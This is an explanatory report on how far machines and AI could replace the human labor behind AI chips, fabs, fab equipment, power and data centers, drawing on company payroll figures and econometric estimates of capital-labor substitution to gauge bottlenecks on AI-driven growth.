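# How far automation can replace human labor in making chips, power and data centers

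## The work behind AI hardware and what substitution means

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings full of servers that need a lot of power and constant cooling. People still design the chips, build and maintain the factories that make them, wire the data centers and repair what breaks. How much of this work machines could take over is an economic question as well as an engineering one, because even when a machine does most of a job, output can depend just as much on the person who does the rest. AI companies have a direct interest in the answer because AI is beginning to do some of the work that produces more AI.

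### From a design to a running server

An AI chip starts as a list of requirements for speed and cost. Design engineers turn the list into a model of the chip's logic and then use software to translate the model into a physical layout of transistors and wires. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie put the design time for a leading chip at a year or longer and note that chip designers such as NVIDIA and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. Much of the effort goes into checking the design before it goes to a factory. Engineers simulate the circuit, scan its code for errors and prove parts of the logic correct.

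The layout then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a material, spread a light-sensitive chemical on top, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The full process takes hundreds of steps and leaves trillions of transistors on the wafer, connected by layers of metal. Automatic handlers carry the wafers from machine to machine, and inspection tools check for defects along the way.

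The process itself is almost fully automatic, but people maintain and improve it. Process engineers develop and adjust the steps so that fewer chips come out defective. Equipment technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines, and operators keep the line going. Scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the staff in American fabs, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). In *Semiconductor Processing Technicians*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,900 workers in that occupation in 2024. The job typically requires a high school diploma and some months of training.

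Wafers usually go from the fab to a packaging plant, which cuts them into individual chips (called dies), tests them and seals the good ones in a protective case. This step has become demanding for AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes the leading method, which places the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that links them. Epoch AI estimates that the processor die leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping. Assembly workers and machines then mount the chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Electronics360 (2026), citing figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte, reported that one AI server rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips of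 all kinds.

Line workers string and repair the high-voltage lines that bring electricity to the site, where electricians install the transformers, switchgear and cabling. Data center technicians bolt down the racks, connect them to the network and the cooling system, and replace failed parts for as long as the building operates.

### Building and running, thinking and handling

Building a facility takes different people from running one. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build and another year or more to equip and ramp up to production. Pipefitters, electricians and other craft workers put up the building and then move on, while engineers and technicians arrive for the equipment and stay to operate it. Karsten and Koslosky worry that crews who have learned to build cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls where fabs process wafers, will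 scatter when the present American construction wave ends, and that the next wave would then start with the same shortage. An industry of constant size could tolerate that, but much of the argument about AI concerns an industry that keeps doubling its output, which would need builders all the time.

Building and running both involve cognitive work, which someone could in principle do at a computer, and manual work, which needs a body on site. Chip design is nearly all cognitive and pulling cable is mostly manual, but many jobs mix the two. An equipment technician works out why a pump is losing vacuum and then takes it apart. A process engineer may spend the day at a screen, but the data come from wafers that a real machine had to process.

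Some of the cognitive work is also hard to learn from a distance. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon AI could keep itself going without people. Lee, a journalist, points to workers in Taiwan who know which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning, which isn't written in any textbook. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, or that AI might become good enough at trial and error to rediscover it.

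### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure replaceability with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Take factory-made and handmade shirts. Suppose factory shirts become one percent cheaper relative to handmade ones, and shoppers respond by buying three percent more factory shirts for every handmade shirt. Then σ is 3. In general, for two goods with quantities X₁ and X₂ and prices p₁ and p₂,

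σ = − (percentage change in X₁/X₂) ÷ (percentage change in p₁/p₂).

The same measure works for inputs to production, with workers and machines in place of shirts, and wages and machine costs in place of shop prices. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarce input holds back output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of AI, illustrates the limiting case of σ = 0 with bicycle frames and wheels. A bicycle maker buys two wheels per frame however cheap wheels become.

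Growth models usually build σ into a CES production function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution", and the function has the form

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labor. A and B measure how productive capital and labor are, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the expression is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the simpler Cobb-Douglas function Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a).

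A small calculation shows how much σ matters. If a is one half and A and B are both 1, one unit each of capital and labor produces one unit of output. Capital then increases while labor stays at one unit.

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Labor share with 10 times the capital | Output with the original capital and no workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 91% | 0 |
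| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 24% | 0.25 |

With σ at 0.5, output stays below 2 however many machines are added. Better machines do not raise this limit, because A multiplies K, so raising A has the same effect as adding capital. An AI system that only made existing equipment more productive would face the same limit. To remove it, AI would have to change σ itself by doing things that previously only workers could do.

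The labor share, the part of the product that goes to workers, starts at one half in every row, then rises in some rows and falls in others. A low labor share is therefore weak evidence that an industry could operate without workers. If workers and machines are complements, the share rises as machines are added, because the remaining workers become the scarce input.

Trammell and Korinek write in their 2025 revision that σ between capital and labor is no higher than 1 today for the economy as a whole. They also treat a constant σ as a simplification. The real value may depend on whether workers are plentiful or scarce, and it may change as technology does, so an estimate from past decades reflects the machines that firms could buy then.

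### Capability, cost and dependence

People arguing about automation often mix up three questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether the machine is cheaper than a person, and whether output still depends on the tasks left to people. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

Lee illustrates the gap between capability and cost with Starship's small wheeled robot, which delivers lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. It worked well when he first saw it, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. He is not sure why, but suspects a mix of repairs, work that people still have to do, and thin margins. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes the related point that AI could be capable of building and maintaining power plants through robots while people keep doing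 the work because nobody has handed it over.

Cost can also change while the robots stay the same. In one model that Trammell and Korinek set out, a firm can use a unit of capital either as ordinary equipment for its workers or as a robot that does the work of θ workers. Building robots pays once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α),

where α is the share of output that equipment earns. With α at one third and a unit of capital that replaces a hundredth of a worker, robots become worthwhile when there are 50 units of capital per worker. Twice as good a robot halves that figure to 25. But an economy that keeps accumulating capital crosses the line anyway, because wages rise along with capital per worker while the cost of a robot stays put. Full automation then arrives eventually without any breakthrough in robotics, provided that machines able to do all the work can exist at some price. The model assumes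 that they can.

Dependence on the remaining human tasks is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Lee argues that for many jobs a robot could do 99 percent of the work and still need a person nearby for the last one percent. If that person could move freely from job to job, the same workforce might support a hundred times the output. Often they can't, because a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine. Hours of work can therefore fall much faster than the number of people needed on site.

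The same issue arises with fabs. Lee doubts that a fab would run dramatically faster without its staff. Cotra answers that the number of fabs matters more than the speed of any one of them. Demand for AI chips is outrunning the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so the economic pressure is to build more fabs. Both can be right, because automation could do little to speed up an existing fab and still matter a great deal if a shortage of people delays the next one.

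### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes thresholds for a whole sector rather than for single tasks. She compares how much output a sector would lose if all its people were removed with how much it would lose if all its machines were. Farming would produce nothing without people, since tractors do not plant and harvest on their own, and she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machines. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because farmers and tractors are complements.

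A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, although people may still be better at many parts of the work. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached supremacy, since anyone trying to win the most games per dollar would leave human players out. Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything physical that AI needs, including chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment and power plants.

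These thresholds correspond only partly to the CES function. If σ is 1 or below, output without workers is zero, so a sector that fits the formula has not reached adequacy. If σ is 2 and capital is ten times its original level, removing workers cuts output by 42 percent and removing machines cuts it by 94 percent, which is past parity. The formula cannot represent supremacy, because an extra worker never lowers output in it. Supremacy can appear only when we also count the resources used to feed people and coordinate with them. A measured σ above 1 would not establish adequacy, because economists estimate σ from moderate shifts in the mix of workers and machines, while adequacy concerns a fab or power plant with no workers at all.

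### Three feedback loops

If AI does more of the work of producing AI, each advance can speed up the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, divides this process into loops according to what AI improves, and the table follows that paper. ASML is the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on wafers.

| Loop | What AI improves | Work that AI takes over | Main delay |
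|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other methods | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Research and design at NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and similar firms | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Years to build new fabs |

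Forethought expects automation to reach software first and chip production last, because production involves the widest range of tasks and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. Whether any of the loops would speed up over time depends on how much extra output each doubling of effort yields.

Forethought acknowledges that the boundaries are rough. It counts chip technology as purely cognitive work, but the experiments behind a new manufacturing process are physical, so the process engineer's job belongs only partly to that loop. Delays also vary within a loop. A fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design at once, while an improvement from ASML has to wait until someone builds the new machine and installs it in a fab. Forethought's main example of chip production also leaves out power plants and data centers, which Cotra includes in AI production. Extra chips need both, so a forecast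 that leaves out electricians and line workers overstates how far automated fabs alone could keep the loop going.

Takeoff speed is the pace at which AI capabilities and their economic effects grow once AI does much of the work of producing AI. It depends on these jobs because software can improve in months, while any step that still needs scarce workers expands only as fast as people can train for it. If machines can replace those workers, growth gets a second source, because higher output funds more research, which raises output again. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call this an economic feedback loop.

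## How much labor each stage of production uses

Companies' current payrolls and headcounts are the simplest evidence of how much work remains for machines to take over. Labor's share can mean its share of a stage's costs or of its value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other companies. Headcount can be measured per unit of physical output, such as a thousand wafers or a megawatt of data center capacity. Annual reports give good figures for fabs and their equipment. Most data center figures come second-hand through trade publications, so any calculation from them is rough.

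### Chip design

Most of the money in chip design goes to engineers. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent $47.4 billion on research and development in the United States in 2021, and about 66 percent of it went to labor, according to *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, which reports survey data from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. NCSES counts pay, benefits, stock compensation and temporary staff as labor. In a paper arguing for a tax deduction on research spending, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) gave a higher average of 75 percent, even though it counted only wages and salaries. The NCSES figure is the better guide because the agency has no stake in the tax question. It is still only a proxy for design, because it also covers the same companies' research on materials and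 manufacturing.

SIA also states that a chip at the most advanced level of technology costs more than $500 million to design. If two thirds of that is labor and an engineer costs $300,000 a year (an assumed round number), one design takes about 1,100 engineer-years.

The same work accounts for a much smaller share of sales. NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, or 8 percent of its $81.6 billion in revenue. If two thirds of that spending is labor, engineers' pay is about 5 percent of revenue. Research and development was 9 percent of revenue a year earlier. The share fell because revenue grew even faster than research and development spending, which rose 58 percent, so the decline is not evidence of automation.

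### Fab operation

TSMC's production costs in 2025 were about NT$1,528 billion, or roughly $49 billion. TSMC paid 15 percent of this, NT$236 billion, to employees. Depreciation, the yearly charge for machines and buildings bought earlier, was NT$638 billion, or 42 percent. Across the whole company, including research and sales staff, employees received about 13 percent of value added.

Labor's 15 percent share of cost varies from year to year, and the same calculation gives 13 percent for 2024. Employee costs in production rose by 44 percent in a year when TSMC's workforce grew by 8 percent and its wafer shipments by 16 percent. Bonuses account for much of the difference. TSMC shares a percentage of its profit with its employees, and these payments reached NT$103 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its total spending on staff. Labor's share of cost therefore rises when chips sell well, even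 if the production process stays the same.

TSMC (2026) reports shipping the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. It had 90,557 employees at the end of that year, or about 6 per 1,000 wafers, down from 6.5 in 2024. The fall could reflect automation, but it could also come from fuller factories, since a fab needs much of its staff whether or not it is busy. TSMC puts its capacity at more than 17 million wafers a year, so the ratio could drop further without any new technology. The ratio also counts all wafers equally, although advanced ones go through more steps than older ones.

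Only 24,917 of TSMC's employees are technicians, or 1.7 per 1,000 wafers. About half are professionals such as engineers, and more than half of the workforce holds a master's degree or a doctorate. The workforce includes research and head office staff, so these figures don't describe a single fab. Still, a robot that could do everything a technician does would replace only a minority of TSMC's employees.

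### Fab equipment

ASML spends a larger share of its sales on staff than TSMC does. ASML (2025) reported personnel expenses of €6.6 billion, equal to 20 percent of the €32.7 billion in sales reported in ASML's *Financial performance*, about 31 percent of its operating costs, and at most 37 percent of its value added. These percentages are approximate because ASML prepared the two sets of figures under different accounting rules.

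ASML sold 535 machines of all kinds in 2025 and had the equivalent of 44,209 full-time workers, or 83 per machine, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. This ratio is a poor measure of efficiency. Sales of lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers, fell from 418 to 327 in a year while the workforce hardly changed, so the number of workers per lithography machine rose by 28 percent. Yet revenue per worker rose by 15 percent, because ASML sold fewer of its cheaper machines and more of its most advanced ones, which print with extreme ultraviolet light and each take far more work to make.

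A quarter of ASML's workers are in manufacturing and supply chain management, 37 percent work in research and development, and 23 percent, about 10,200 people, work in customer support and sales. This last group includes the field engineers who install and repair ASML's machines in customers' fabs but are not counted in those fabs' headcounts.

### Power and data centers

TSMC's accounts can represent much of chipmaking, but no single company's accounts can do the same for power plants and transmission lines. Utilities often hire contractors to build them, so the contractors' payrolls appear in the utility's accounts as part of the price of the plant. Labor also varies greatly by technology. Building a nuclear plant can take thousands of workers years, while a solar farm takes perhaps a few hundred workers months, so an average of the two would not be accurate for either.

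A workforce study cited by Chmura, a labor market data company, found that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months and employs 0.7 to 2.0 construction workers per megawatt at its peak. If the crew stayed at its peak size throughout, which overstates the total, each megawatt would take 1 to 6 worker-years. At an assumed $150,000 per worker-year, that labor would cost $0.2 million to $0.9 million per megawatt.

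CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports estimates by the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield that the whole building costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, without the chips. On-site labor would then be somewhere between 1 and 10 percent of the cost.

This range may be too low. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by an infrastructure company, reports that each very large project employs about 850 construction workers over 18 months, but it does not relate that number to the project's size. If such a project had 100 megawatts of capacity and all 850 worked the full period, each megawatt would take about 13 worker-years, and labor's share could reach about 20 percent.

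Bricks & Bytes, a construction newsletter, gives a much higher estimate, which it attributes to the electricians' union IBEW: electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center. That share would normally include the transformers, switchgear and cable that electricians install, so it does not measure their pay. It is also far above the 21 percent that the Cushman & Wakefield guide gives for power infrastructure, the largest item in the guide. The two sources may define electrical work differently.

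A finished data center typically employs from a few dozen to a few hundred people, who account for a small part of its costs. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt campus has 250 permanent staff who each cost $100,000 a year, runs at full load, and pays $70 per megawatt-hour for electricity. It would spend $25 million a year on staff and about $610 million on electricity. Buildings at the low end of the Cushman & Wakefield range would add $445 million a year if the owner spread their cost over 20 years. Staff would account for about 2 percent of the total, and less if the total included chips.

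Building that campus would take 700 to 2,000 workers at the peak by the ratio cited by Chmura, which also notes that large campuses can need thousands at once. Whether construction or operation takes more labor depends on how fast the industry grows. If the industry stayed the same size and replaced each campus after 20 years, construction would take 50 to 300 worker-years per campus each year, compared with 250 for operation. If capacity doubled every year, construction would take 1,000 to 6,000 worker-years per existing campus each year.

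The table collects the figures. The rows for data centers, and the number of engineer-years per chip design, depend on the assumptions described above.

| Stage | Labor's share | People per unit of output | Country and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 66% of research and development spending | About 1,100 engineer-years per leading design | United States, 2021 (share) and 2024 (cost per design) |
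| Fab operation | 15% of production cost, 13% of value added | 6 employees per 1,000 wafers | Taiwanese company, worldwide operations, 2025 |
| Fab equipment | 31% of operating cost, at most 37% of value added | 83 workers per machine sold | Dutch company, worldwide operations, 2025 |
| Power plant and grid construction | No single figure | Depends on the type of plant | n/a |
| Data center construction | Roughly 1–20% of cost, without chips | 0.7–2.0 workers per megawatt at the peak | United States (costs also Canada), 2026 |
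| Data center operation | About 2% of yearly cost, without chips | 0.25 workers per megawatt | Invented example |

### Labor inside purchased inputs

All these shares cover direct labor, the people whom a company or its building contractors pay for the work itself. Total labor content adds the pay that went into everything the company buys. If direct labor is 10 percent of cost, purchased inputs are 50 percent, and 30 percent of the cost of those inputs is labor, then

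total labor content = 10% + 50% × 30% = 25%.

The 30 percent has to include the labor of the suppliers' own suppliers. If it covered only the suppliers' staff, and every supplier spent half its costs on inputs of the same kind, the sum would continue as 10 + 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 and so on, and approach 40 percent. Economists can do this calculation for a whole economy with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

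The ordinary calculation leaves out machines and buildings because national accounts treat their purchase as investment. This is a serious omission for a fab. TSMC added NT$1,161 billion of plant and equipment in 2025, nearly three times what it spent on all its employees. The pay of the crews who built its fabs and the engineers who assembled its lithography machines enters TSMC's production costs only later, as depreciation.

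A rough correction is to treat all of TSMC's production cost except its own production payroll as purchases from other companies. If labor made up 30 percent of those purchases, total labor would be about 41 percent of production cost instead of 15 percent. Nobody has measured that 30 percent, but it seems plausible because ASML's payroll alone equals 20 percent of its sales, not counting the people who work for its 5,100 suppliers.

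Profit, by contrast, lowers labor's share of an input's price. When a data center buys a chip from NVIDIA, about three quarters of the price is NVIDIA's gross profit, the part left after the cost of making the chip. NVIDIA pays its designers out of that profit, but the research figures show that they receive only a small part of it. An expensive input can therefore contain little labor, so the calculation should use what suppliers spend on people rather than the prices they charge.

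The direct figures also depend on which workers a company employs itself. TSMC used more than 1,800 external security staff in 2025, who are not among its 90,557 employees. If a fab outsources its maintenance, its headcount per wafer falls, even though the same number of people work in the building and its machines can do no more than before. Hiring contractors' staff as employees has the opposite effect, making a company appear more dependent on labor.

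### What a small share means

If direct labor is a small share of a product's price, cheaper labor would lower that price only slightly. TSMC received about $8,200 for each wafer it shipped in 2025 and spent about $500 of that on production workers. If they had worked for nothing and TSMC had passed on the whole saving, its prices would have fallen by 6 percent. AI companies already pay high prices for chips, so a 6 percent discount would not greatly change how much computing power they can afford.

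This assumes that TSMC would keep using the same mix of people and machines. If labor became free, a company would use more of it and save on other inputs, so the gain could be larger. The size of the gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. When labor is 10 percent of cost, free labor lowers costs by 10 percent if σ is 0 and by 19 percent if σ is 0.5. At a σ of 1 or above, costs in the formula can fall toward zero, which mostly shows that it should not be applied to so extreme a case. Total labor content also matters, because if AI made suppliers' labor free too, the savings would accumulate along the chain, although the suppliers might keep part of them as profit.

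A low share doesn't show that production could go on without the workers. In a competitive market, a labor share of 10 percent means that losing one percent of the workers reduces output by about 0.1 percent. It would be natural to conclude that losing all of them reduces output by 10 percent, but that is wrong whenever workers and machines are complements. With σ at 0.5 and the machines unchanged, the CES function from the previous section gives these results:

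| Workers lost | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Losing the first few workers does little harm, because the rest can cover for them. As the workforce shrinks, each remaining worker becomes more important, and employers would pay more to keep them. The present wage bill doesn't reflect this, because it is the number of workers times their current wage. That wage depends on how many people can do the job today, and it may be unrelated to the damage if nobody did it.

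The pay of ASML's field engineers, who repair its lithography machines, is a tiny part of the price of a chip, and a fab could probably manage for a while with somewhat fewer of them. But if there were none, and no one else knew how to repair the machines, a broken one would stay broken. Each wafer has to pass through lithography machines many times, and the fab's other equipment and staff could not make up for the loss.

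Some economic models of AI allow for this dependence. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, includes bottlenecks from inputs that grow slowly or not at all. Whether workers are such an input depends on σ and on how quickly their numbers can grow, and payroll figures don't measure either of these.

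## Statistical estimates of how easily capital replaces labor

Economists estimate σ from how firms choose between hiring people and buying equipment. Firms use more machines per worker where wages are high relative to the cost of machines, and σ measures how strongly they respond. Such estimates date back to the early 1960s and mostly cover manufacturing and whole economies. The more careful ones put σ below 1, which means that capital and labor have been complements. If that also held for AI production, a fixed workforce would limit output, but the limit varies enormously across published estimates of σ.

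### How economists estimate σ

A firm that produces at the lowest possible cost chooses its capital K and labor L so that

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r),

where w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, including interest and wear. Economists collect these four quantities for many plants, industries or years and fit a line, whose slope is σ. If relative wages are 10 percent higher in one region and firms there use 5 percent more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5.

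New technology can distort this calculation. Suppose that over a decade wages rise by 10 percent, machine costs stay the same and capital per worker rises by 15 percent. σ could be 1.5, or it could be 0.5, with better machines accounting for the other 10 percentage points. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) recounts a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that economists cannot distinguish such cases from a history of output, inputs and marginal products. To estimate σ, they have to assume something about how technology changed or find wages that differ for reasons unrelated to technology.

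Estimates of σ also depend on the choice of equation. One equation relates labor per unit of output to the wage, and another relates capital per unit of output to the cost of capital. The two give different values of σ in practice, although in theory they should agree. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, report that the wage equation consistently gives the higher estimate in several American studies, including Young's *U.S. Elasticities of Substitution and Factor Augmentation at the Industry Level* (2012).

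### From single plants to a whole sector

Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem of changing technology by comparing plants at one point in time. Using the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, they compare plants in the same narrow industry across high-wage and low-wage areas. Machines cost roughly the same nationwide, while local wage differences last for decades, so the comparison captures a long-run response. They estimate that σ within a plant is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

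Wages might be high in some areas because workers there are more skilled, which would push the estimate toward 1. To check this, Oberfield and Raval repeated the analysis using only wage differences they could trace to outside causes. One such cause is climate, since people accept lower pay in pleasant places. Another is growth among local employers outside manufacturing, which forces factories to pay more. The estimates stayed between 0.3 and 0.6.

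A whole sector can substitute more than any of its plants, because customers move too. When wages rise, plants that rely on machinery gain sales from plants that rely on labor. In the simplest version of the model,

σ(sector) = (1 − χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε.

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor, from 0 (all alike) to 1 (some use only machines and the others only workers). In 1987 χ averaged about 0.1 and σ within plants averaged 0.43. The full model replaces ε with a broader figure that allows for purchased materials and averaged 2.9. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, in line with the average Oberfield and Raval report for industries. Shifts between industries raise it to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole.

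The estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labor for manufacturing as a whole had fallen to 0.54 by 2007, and about half of the drop occurred because customers had become less responsive to price. The working paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), put the elasticity at a stable 0.7 or so since 1970, but the published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. The lower estimates for single plants are probably a better guide for advanced chips, because TSMC's customers can't easily switch to a rival that uses fewer workers.

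σ also depends on how long plants have had to adjust. When Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over the years, σ was 0.21 at first and 0.34 after full adjustment. A company that wants to expand within a year or two therefore has fewer ways to save labor than one with time to redesign its factories.

### What thousands of estimates add up to

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) gathered 3,186 estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, from 121 published studies. Selective publication accounts for much of their 0.9 average, which is close enough to 1 to seem to justify the Cobb-Douglas function that most economic models use. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one tend to discard it and try another specification. Estimates that are too high by the same amount look plausible and get published,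 which pulls the average up.

Imprecise estimates are higher on average than precise ones. If researchers published every result, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Positive estimates are also about six times as likely to be published as negative ones. After correcting for this selective publication in several ways, Gechert and colleagues arrive at an average of about 0.5.

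They then ask what the literature would imply if every study had used the best methods, and get 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.6. Two choices account for most of the further drop. They favor comparisons between industries, which give lower values than comparisons between countries, because countries may differ in many unmeasured ways. They also favor studies that include the cost of capital, because ignoring it gives values that are too high by 0.2 or more. Both choices are sensible, but they are judgments, and with country-level data the best-practice figure would be 0.5.

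In a second survey, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) analyzed 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They attribute most of the disagreement among studies to how each one models technical change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that those assumptions make little systematic difference. Gechert and colleagues also write that no earlier work had dealt with publication bias. If so, the upper end of the US range is probably too high.

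Both surveys reject a value of 1. The evidence on how far below 1 the true value lies is much weaker, and any value from 0.3 to 0.7 has reasonable support.

### Electronics, power and construction

The closest estimates for the industries involved in AI production are in the *CES Aggregation Online Appendix* to Oberfield and Raval's paper. The ranges below cover three census years (1997, 2002 and 2007) and three ways of measuring or isolating wage differences.

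| Industry | Products relevant to AI | σ within plants |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | Chips, servers | 0.44–0.63 |
| Electrical equipment | Transformers, switchgear | 0.25–0.66 |
| Machinery | Chipmaking equipment, turbines, cooling systems | 0.15–0.59 |

All of these values are below 1, and the one for electronics is fairly stable. However, it describes a modern fab only loosely, because the electronics category included about 9,200 plants in 1997, very few of them at the leading edge of chipmaking, and the data end in 2007.

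The census leaves out construction and utilities, so this method gives no figure for the crews who build data centers or run power plants. The surveys provide only indirect evidence. Knoblach and colleagues found that most industry estimates do not differ significantly from the one for the whole economy, and Gechert and colleagues found no systematic differences between sectors. But the estimates are so noisy that they would often fail to reveal a real difference. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 is a reasonable default for construction and power, though it is not a measurement of electricians' work.

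### The ceiling on output

To find how high output can go with a fixed workforce, write the CES function relative to a starting point at which output is Y₀, labor is L₀ and everything else is K₀. If s is labor's share at the start,

Y/Y₀ = [(1 − s)(K/K₀)^ρ + s(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Labor stays at L₀, so the second term in the brackets is simply s. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so (K/K₀)^ρ shrinks toward zero as K grows without limit. Only s remains in the brackets, and output approaches

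Y/Y₀ = s^(1/ρ) = s^(−σ/(1−σ)).

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. A labor share of 15 percent matches payroll's share of TSMC's production cost. A share of 30 percent also includes some of the labor used to make the things a fab buys.

| σ | 10 times everything else (30% share) | 100 times everything else (30% share) | Ceiling (30% share) | Ceiling (15% share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
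| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 17 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 19 | 51,000 | 26 million |
| 1 | 5.0 | 25 | None | None |

Small differences in σ have large effects on the ceiling. The range of σ from Knoblach and colleagues, 0.45 to 0.87, would put the ceiling between 2.7 and about 3,200 times the starting level. The confidence interval from Gechert and colleagues would put it between no growth and about sixfold growth. The exponent grows without bound as σ approaches 1, so even a much better estimate of σ near the upper end would leave the ceiling uncertain.

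A ceiling on output can also be too high to matter. With σ at 0.9, output could in principle grow 51,000-fold, but a hundredfold increase in every input except labor raises it only 19-fold. That is not much less than the 25-fold rise when σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. With σ at 0.3, output practically stops growing before equipment has increased tenfold.

The ceiling rises in proportion to the size of the workforce and the productivity of each worker. If AI helped every technician look after twice as many machines, the ceiling would double. Better machines alone would not raise it. The formula also keeps σ constant, even at ratios of machines to workers that no factory has used.

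### Computing power and researchers at AI companies

The same question arises in the software loop, with computing power in place of machines. AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. If AI made the thinking plentiful, computing power would be the scarce input, and σ would determine how much that slowed research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this σ. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job sites, and the price of computing from rental rates for AI chips. They then fitted the same kind of line as in studies of factories, relating research computing per employee to the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

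This gave a σ of 2.58, which means computing power and researchers are strong substitutes. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending grew.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second specification, because useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading models. They estimated the number of these frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research computing by the computing it uses for training. On this measure σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are perfect complements. The second specification reverses the first result because models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than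 wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they could not replace experiments with more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either result. The data for the first are better, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first specification were right.

A more basic weakness of the data is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing goes to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that every company has enough computing to run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the mix of experiments and people varies only with headcount. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also list the small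 sample and the partly imputed wages as limits.

Even the finding of strong substitutes (σ = 2.58) depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing. When they calculated it another way, σ fell to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, and the margin of error is wide enough to allow either. The study is a useful template for work with better data, but its two estimates do little to narrow the range of plausible values for σ.

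### Machines that replace the operator

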